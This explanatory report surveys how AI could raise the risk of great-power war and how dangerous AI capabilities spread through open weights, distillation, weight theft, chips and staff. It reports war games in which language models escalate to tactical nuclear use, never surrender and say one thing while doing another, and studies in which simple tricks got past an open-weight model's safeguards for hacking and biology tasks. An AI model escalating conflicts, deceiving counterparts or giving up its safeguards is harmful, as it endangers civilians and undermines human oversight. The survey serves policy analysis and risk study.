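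In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would work. To deter a rival, a state would need to see how far the rival's project had got, be able to stop it, know when to act, and keep the conflict from spreading. Mazarr restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

A state would struggle to judge its rival's progress. Satellites can find a data centre and help estimate its computing power, but they can't show what the models inside can do. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about this would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Recent experience supports him. METR's evaluators found much of their evidence ambiguous even with Anthropic's help, and the US government learned of Mythos only after the company had begun to use it. A foreign spy might learn more than either,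 but a government would take a great risk by relying on that.

Stopping the project would also be hard. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a plan to cripple a whole industry but weaker against a plan to delay one project, since the largest training runs depend on a few enormous sites. But a developer can copy a model's weights to another site, repair a damaged building or rerun a spoiled training run. A state might therefore have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would give its rival a reason to hide and disperse the work. The threat of attack would matter most if the rival reached superintelligence, but by then the rival might be able to block any further attack.

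The scheme also needs a threshold at which a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that improves itself with little human help. Mazarr replies that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Nobody can say with confidence, for example, whether the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic is an early stage of an intelligence explosion or an ordinary gain in productivity. A government could choose a threshold anyway, such as a certain amount of computing power. But Mueller notes that a rival that knows the precise threshold also knows how far it can safely go, and leaders tend to dislike promises that leave them no choice.

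Keeping the conflict limited might be the hardest of all. The country losing a race might welcome an exchange in which both sides lost data centres, because the leader would lose more. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse than attacking its data centres in return, so a small attack could grow into a large one. A hidden attack might not bring retaliation, but when attacks are hidden, a country might also blame the wrong attacker or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side is almost paranoid about the other.

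The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than MAIM's name suggests. Nuclear peace depended on each superpower being able to strike back, so that neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on countries striking first to keep the peace. In a model by Root, two countries that play the game only once choose to sabotage each other. The threat of sabotage might therefore lead to a lot of actual sabotage and very little restraint.

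Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably reply to some of these objections that a threat can work without being certain, and that a company might hesitate to spend billions of dollars on a training run that a foreign government had a fair chance of ruining. They are also right that a great power is unlikely to do nothing if it believes its survival is at stake. But MAIM has done poorly as a prediction so far. American companies have kept building larger data centres and more capable models, with no public sign that fear of Chinese sabotage has slowed them. Mazarr finds that officials in neither country seem to expect a sudden defeat. If they came to expect one, they might start to behave as Hendrycks and colleagues predict, but the problems with intelligence, thresholds and escalation would remain.

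### How much depends on what leaders believe?

James Fearon argues that AI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, but his argument would only prevent a war if governments believed it. Mueller therefore thinks that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than how fast it is coming or what it will do. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

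Some evidence comes from a series of RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which human players advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, and that depended on how they defined AGI.

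In a longer-running game, players act as governments and technology companies in an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI. The game's developers, who have run dozens of sessions, say that concern about this has grown over time. However, players risk nothing and expect AI to be dramatic, so these exercises are better at showing which beliefs make people aggressive than how likely a war is.

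If beliefs matter this much, people who describe AGI as a decisive weapon bear some responsibility for the risk of war. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it leads the race and its rival is nervous. But he admits that companies and investors have strong reasons to oversell it, and more influence over public expectations than the government has. His advice also creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks AGI will be decisive, because warning leaders may help them prepare but may also persuade them that they have to strike.

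### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the opening chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. States will then know that something important is coming, but not how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what they would go to war over. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten this period. It might also produce AI systems that could forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, making leaders less likely to misread each other.

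Burdette and Demelash reach almost the opposite view of speed, finding that the expectation of rapid change makes an attack more likely. Both views could be right, because a shorter transition gives states less time to blunder but may also make each year more dangerous. If a slow transition lasts ten years with a 1 per cent chance of war in each, the total risk is just under 10 per cent. If a fast transition lasts only two years but the chance of war is 5 per cent in each, the total is about the same. Speed therefore reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk grows by a smaller factor than the transition shrinks.

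Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to see test results, the amount of computing power used and other signs of progress, even if companies keep their methods secret. A race tends to reduce this openness, because a country that reveals its progress may help its rival. Kreps recognises this as a prisoner's dilemma and hopes that states will open up in small, checkable steps. But openness can also make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that can see a rival close behind them take more risks.

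Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. On that timeline, decades of suspicion would be a serious danger, and there would be plenty of time to agree on what to disclose. AI has since advanced so quickly that the uncertain period may be much shorter, whatever governments want. The case for openness is the part of the argument that still applies, and it doesn't require anyone to go faster.

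### How can a state discourage an attack?

Mueller sorts the options into three groups, each with a weakness. A state can protect its AI programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or give its rival less reason to attack by reassuring it.

A state can protect its AI facilities by hiding and dispersing them, strengthening them against missiles and hackers, and keeping spare capacity. These measures work whether or not the rival believes the state's promises or threats. But they cost money in advance and slow the work, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. A failed attack must also harm the attacker, because a state with nothing to lose may try even an attack that is unlikely to succeed. A government could go further and destroy the rival's means of attack first, but that could start the war it was trying to avoid.

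Threats are cheaper, particularly for a country that already has powerful armed forces. They work best against a large attack that nobody could carry out anonymously, such as the bombing of American data centres, and less well against a hacker who expects to remain hidden. Better ways to trace attacks would therefore help, and Mueller sees almost no drawback to them.

Reassurance could include joint projects, exchanges of technology and more openness. It is hardest to achieve between the states that need it most. Chinese officials are likely to judge America by what it does, and a few gestures of restraint won't outweigh talk of global dominance. Reassurance can also conflict with protection. Openness calms a rival but may also reveal where to strike. A country that deliberately leaves its data centres exposed shows that it can't escape punishment, but it also makes an attack easier.

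Two RAND proposals emphasise protection. Mazarr suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and make their infrastructure hard to disable. The promise would be weak on its own because neither country trusts the other, but protection would make it less risky to believe. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make America's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first and however long it takes. Unlike MAIM, these proposals would still be useful if leaders misjudged how far a rival had got. They would do less for a government that really was about to lose its independence to a superintelligence.

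### Could military AI turn a crisis into a war?

A war could also start over a familiar dispute, with AI making the crisis harder to manage. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene. It also mentions that military planners might rely on AI recommendations they can't explain and that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

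The standard example of why time and human judgement matter comes from 1983. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a Soviet computer system mistook sunlight on the tops of clouds for missiles and warned of an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was a false alarm and reported it as one. A better system might not have made that mistake, but officers would also have trusted it more and might have been less willing to overrule it when it was wrong.

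AI could also mislead leaders about who would win a war. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had broken into its forces' systems, so both sides would expect to win. Fearon is more hopeful, because commanders who can never be sure that their systems are free of enemy hackers may be less willing to start any complicated operation. Which effect is stronger depends on whether leaders assume that their own systems have been hacked or only that the enemy's have.

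Mueller argues that leaders choose to go to war, even if they choose badly, and thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war any time soon. The most plausible danger is therefore that AI leads people to choose badly by giving them a false picture of the situation, leaving them too little time to check it, or making them too confident in its answers.

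The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an example from real combat. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

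Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a person makes the final decision to strike, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab. But if an officer has a minute or two for each target, approving a strike may mean little more than accepting the system's list.

Maven didn't cause this war, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after a mistake. The same error could matter more in a war near China or Russia. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because, according to the American account, planners had relied on outdated maps. The bombing caused a serious crisis but no war, partly because the two governments had weeks to deal with it. A faster campaign would produce more such errors and leave less time between them.

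### What do language models do in a simulated nuclear crisis?

Governments are exploring whether AI could help analyse intelligence and plan for crises, so researchers have begun to test how language models reason about war. Discover Magazine describes earlier war games by Rivera and colleagues in which commercial models each ran a country. On each turn, a model could calm the situation, act neutrally or escalate, with options ranging from messaging allies to launching a nuclear attack. The results suggested that the models were more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

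In 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more detailed simulation with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They chose their moves from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could say one thing and do another. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered, however badly it was losing, and threats more often provoked the other side than made it back down. The models also played very differently from one another.

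These results are a good reason not to let such models make nuclear decisions, but they are weak evidence of how likely a nuclear war is. There were only 21 games, the designer had made the crisis severe, and the rules included nuclear weapons among many options. A model may also treat such an exercise as a story or a contest, since nobody dies. The 95 per cent figure would be more informative if it could be compared with the figure for experienced officials playing the same game. No government has proposed to let a chatbot command its nuclear forces, and a model that advised a cautious president would have much less influence than one that played the president.

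The difference between the models may matter more in practice than the average. If two governments relied on different models for advice, each might misjudge how the other's model would interpret a threat. Rendall and colleagues note Payne's earlier argument that AI is badly suited to tasks that need empathy and an understanding of context. In the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

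### Do promises of human control solve the problem?

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. These promises were easy to make and are fairly believable, because no leader wants to hand over the most important power of the office.

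Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep such promises. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might find such a system attractive today. If rivals' AI made that fear stronger, the pressure to automate would grow in the countries with the least to gain from the promise.

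A state can also keep the promise and still depend heavily on AI. The promise covers the decision to launch, but AI may help detect an attack, judge whether it is real and recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only information has passed through systems that nobody in the room can explain, has only limited control. Rendall and colleagues add that an enemy might deliberately deceive those systems, since current models are vulnerable to clever manipulation. Independent sources of warning and more time to decide would therefore help, as well as a person with the final say.

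### Can small wars draw in the great powers?

Most wars don't begin between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how smaller ones could draw them in. They break the risk into four parts:

Risk of great-power war = rate of small wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share in which leaders defuse that pressure)

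The last part, how often leaders defuse dangerous crises, deserves the most attention because a small change in it can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that five small wars begin each year, a fifth of them draw in rival great powers, and a fifth of those become dangerous. That makes one dangerous crisis every five years. If leaders defuse 98 per cent of such crises, the yearly risk of a great-power war is 0.4 per cent. If they defuse 96 per cent, it is 0.8 per cent. The risk doubles because the share of crises they fail to defuse doubles, from 2 per cent to 4. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one great-power war would rise from about 15 per cent to 27.

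During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of wars, none of which led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was considerable and that leaders prevented such a war by managing it successfully. From 1977 to 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, or nearly three a week. In 58 cases where a great power had committed to defending an ally, the commitment failed to prevent escalation about 41 per cent of the time.

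A record without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems that leaders can reliably defuse crises. If there had been 30 dangerous crises and leaders had a 98 per cent chance of defusing each one, they would have got through all 30 about 55 per cent of the time. With a 96 per cent chance, they would still have done so 29 per cent of the time, so the record is compatible with either rate. Whether the record has no failures also depends on what counts as a great-power war, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea.

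Kempkey and colleagues think that Cold War leaders succeeded because they had direct lines of communication, hours to decide, some distance from the forces they supported, and a shared understanding of what would provoke nuclear war. AI could weaken several of these. An autonomous weapon supplied to one side might hit a great power's ship by mistake, and faked videos could make it harder to find out what happened. Cheap drones also make it easier to join a distant war. This might matter, for example, in the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could trigger America's treaty with the Philippines, and in Sudan, where at least six foreign states support one side or another.

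AI could also help leaders to defuse a crisis, for example by giving earlier warning or exposing a fake. Great powers often support other people's wars because this lets them pursue limited aims without fighting each other. If AI makes such support easier to deny, it may reduce the pressure to retaliate. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI is "somewhat likely" to raise the danger from these wars, but that the increase may be small. It would also be very hard to detect in time. For example, if leaders defused 98 per cent of 50 dangerous crises, one would end in war, and if they defused 96 per cent, two would.

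## How do dangerous AI capabilities spread?

A dangerous capability can spread from the company that first has it through published research, open-weight models, distillation, theft of weights, access to chips, staff who change jobs, and experience in war. Open-weight releases and theft give the recipient a complete working model, while the other channels provide only ideas, model outputs, hardware or skill, and the recipient has to supply the rest.

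### Published research

When researchers publish a paper, readers get its method immediately and for free. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. To use a published method, readers still need chips, data and engineers who can work out what the paper leaves out. Only the researchers and their employers can easily stop a method from spreading this way, and only before publication.

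The leading American companies now keep many of their methods secret, but just knowing that something is possible helps a rival. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining the training method in detail. About four months later, DeepSeek matched the early version of o1 with R1, and published R1's weights and a description of how it was trained.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because the fix shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The model identified flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users, then built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could have read users'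 files and stolen their saved passwords just by getting them to open a web page. Mozilla could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, but hiding them would be awkward because it develops Firefox's code in public.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the complete model and pay only for the hardware to run it. The developer can decide not to publish the weights, and its government could forbid publication, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors. Having the weights also lets a hospital use the model without sharing its patients' data, and helps researchers study how models work.

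Some recent models had few safeguards to remove. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Zhipu, and report that Anthropic's models resisted the same tricks. But an independent non-profit, SaferAI, found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

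Capabilities can also spread quickly through this channel. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive had expected rivals to take six to twelve months to match that model. Fasano and colleagues say that both models can build complete attacks on their own, although GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

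### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to count the time since a closed model first reached its score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

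Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI has a general index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from the index's cybersecurity version. AISI tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests, whose questions anyone can see, with private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
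|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The gap between public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, so the real lag may be longer than three months. The cybersecurity figures are also uncertain, since some of the scores behind Epoch AI's index come from only a few tests. AISI's lower figure comes from the short tasks and its higher one from the simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a plan over many steps.

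In 2025 AISI measured a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to ten months. The lag hasn't clearly shrunk since July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. But even if the lag stays constant, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous.

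All these lags are counted from the date a closed model is released or announced, and its developer has the model before then. A rival government therefore trails the best American models by more than the table shows. For people who defend computer networks, the lag is roughly how long they have to prepare before criminals can use a similar model without safeguards.

This warning still has some value for the newest hacking abilities, because a few months are enough to fix many known flaws, though not to replace a hospital's old computers. Some think it is now worth little. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent preparation. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes them to believe that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be confined to well-meaning users.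 That is true of abilities that open models already have, but less true of the newest ones.

### How fast do costs fall?

A given AI capability soon becomes much cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

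Suppose it costs $1 million today to search a large body of software for flaws. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it will be about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. A small criminal group could then afford a project that previously only a government or a large company could.

Costs could fall more slowly in practice. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year once that level is two years old. At the slower rate, the $1 million search would still cost about $45,000 after two years. The rate also varied by subject, from games (7- to 10-fold a year) to mathematics (16- to 19-fold). The cost of a real attack is also harder to estimate than the cost of answering test questions, because an attack involves failed attempts and needs people to check the results.

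Unlike the cost of running a model, the cost of training the most advanced models is rising about 3.5-fold a year, or about 12-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI (2026). It is therefore getting more expensive to build a leading model and cheaper to follow one, so anyone who can't afford to lead has a stronger reason to copy.

### The dispute over distillation

One way to copy a model's capabilities is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The copier gets examples of the stronger model's answers and sometimes of its reasoning, but not its weights. It still needs a decent model of its own to train.

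The answers needed to copy a model cost little compared with the research that made them possible. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000. A copier can start as soon as the model is on sale, without waiting for a publication or leak.

In September 2026 three American security agencies jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say they had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but say the companies broke the American firms' terms of use and saved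 a great deal of time and money.

The companies allegedly hid behind cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. American companies can close accounts, hide their models' reasoning and watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but each new check inconveniences honest customers.

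China replies that distillation is a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in talks with the United States in July. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' answers, partly to make up for the shortage of chips.

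Moonshot says that the big improvement in its earlier model, Kimi K3, came from its own design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) adds in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved the model further after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and K3.1 Pro only 64. If distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, the stronger defences should have widened that gap.

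This is only weak evidence that distillation is one factor among several, because Moonshot could have used answers it had already collected or got around the defences. A company can also design a better model and train it on someone else's answers. Distillation's share of Chinese progress matters for policy. If it explains most of that progress, better defences at a few American companies could slow it considerably, but if it explains only a little, those defences will mostly protect the companies' business.

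Some of the copying has a military purpose. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. The papers and patents don't show whether the armed forces use these systems.

### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the entire model, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take nearly 12 days. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

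*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines five levels of security by which attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One skilled professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
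| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The leading companies seem to be at about level 3, though they may not fully meet it. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to keep out criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically targeted the company. RAND judged that the leading companies couldn't yet reliably keep out skilled state-backed hackers, which also puts them below level 4. Companies disclose little about their defences, so outsiders can't tell how much these have improved since.

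RAND puts the cost of a standard state operation to steal a model's weights at up to $10 million, far less than the cost of training a leading model, and the difference grows as training costs rise. Models that are good at finding software flaws could make theft cheaper, although they also help defenders. Weights can also leak without a break-in, as in March 2023, when someone posted those of Meta's first Llama model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

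### Chips, staff and experience of war

Chips let the recipient run and improve whatever arrives through the other channels. Governments can restrict chip sales and cloud companies can refuse to rent chips out, but both measures are easier to enforce against large users, and even then some chips get through. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Small users are much harder to stop, since anyone can rent $1,000 of computing, and many will soon not need to rent it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the leading models within about a year.

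Staff at AI companies know things that research papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from breaking down. A rival can acquire this knowledge for the price of a salary if an employee is willing to move. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so methods spread quickly among the companies there. Governments can try to limit the spread between countries by refusing visas and prosecuting people who take documents. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

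It is harder to stop people from taking what they remember, and pressure on foreign scientists can backfire. In the 1950s American officials suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist ties and restricted his movements for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

In war, people learn to use a technology against an enemy who is trying to stop them. Kempkey and colleagues say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share such lessons. Armed groups learn too. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In 2025, Ukrainian investigators were reportedly looking into whether people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly attack drones. Such training can't explain the earlier increase, since the reports came two years later. Armies can vet their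 volunteers, but they can't stop other people from learning by watching a war.

### Is having a model enough?

A model doesn't give its owner the skill, materials and organisation that many attacks require. The cartels, for example, needed pilots, workshops, explosives and a supply of drones. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from conflict zones so far. Their evidence suggests that practical skill remains an obstacle for people who have only a model, but that it can also spread from one group to another.

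The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard it can be to make and use biological and chemical weapons. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. Its members made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but a well-executed attack could have killed far more. An AI adviser might have corrected some of their mistakes, but it couldn't have done the laboratory work.

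Kempkey and colleagues break down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. They think AI will probably increase the first two by helping people plan, while physical obstacles limit the third. But if AI doubled both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, the expected harm would quadruple without any single attack becoming worse. These are judgements about the direction of AI's effect, and nobody has measured its size.

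Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, so a model can supply more of what an attacker needs, though not everything. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about step 11, even though no one was defending the network. The attack on Firefox also needed someone to lure victims to a web page, and a criminal would then have to turn stolen passwords into money without getting caught. These limits may partly explain why, by mid-September, record numbers of disclosed flaws had not led to a matching rise in attacks.

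States already have laboratories, trained hackers and people to organise them, so a model almost immediately adds to their capabilities, at least in cyber operations. Small groups gain less at first, but newer models can carry out longer plans with less help, which makes up for some of the skill and organisation these groups lack. The models do much less to help a group obtain explosives or grow a dangerous microbe.

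## Is it better to block the spread of AI capabilities or to prepare for it?

Blocking an AI capability makes people less safe if the capability would help defenders more than attackers once both had it. If it would help attackers more, blocking it may be worthwhile, provided that the block lasts long enough and its drawbacks aren't too great. On this basis, Hendrycks and colleagues propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that technologies that favour defence should spread freely, while those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe should be restricted. They consider it debatable what to do about technologies that favour attack but cause only local harm.

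### How the balance shifts

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to defend. One traditional way to measure it is by spending. If a country has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this measure treats the ratio as fixed. If the defender spends $2 million, the attacker may need much more or much less than $6 million.

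Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many conflicts, extra spending by both sides first helps the attacker, who can exploit more gaps, and later helps the defender, who closes them all. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it, but a wall twice as long can stop the attack. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

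They expect the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* useful flaws. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20, the attacker can expect 16 useful ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, but if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws should therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

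However, this formula counts a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. If defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find, the attacker has *A* × (*N* − *fD*)/*N* useful flaws, and the result can be very different.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Useful to the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
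| 50 | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 | 74 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, they never gain the advantage, however good the search tools become. The model also doesn't include the flaws that new code adds. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who fixes them promptly.

Some kinds of conflict may have no turning point. In missile defence, for example, each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, about twice as many missiles get through.

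*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask whether the balance favours attackers or defenders. It argues that "balance" can refer to cost, damage, difficulty or the temptation to attack, and that the right policy is to help defenders in any case. This is good advice for people who build defences, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs at least a rough idea of whether that model would help attackers more than defenders.

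### Are defenders fixing what AI finds?

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. One model, Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic says the model also found a way to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which would make a fake bank site look genuine.

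Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. So maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In the previous two months, the ledger had gained 15 fixes and nearly 12,000 new findings, most of which Anthropic had not yet checked or reported.

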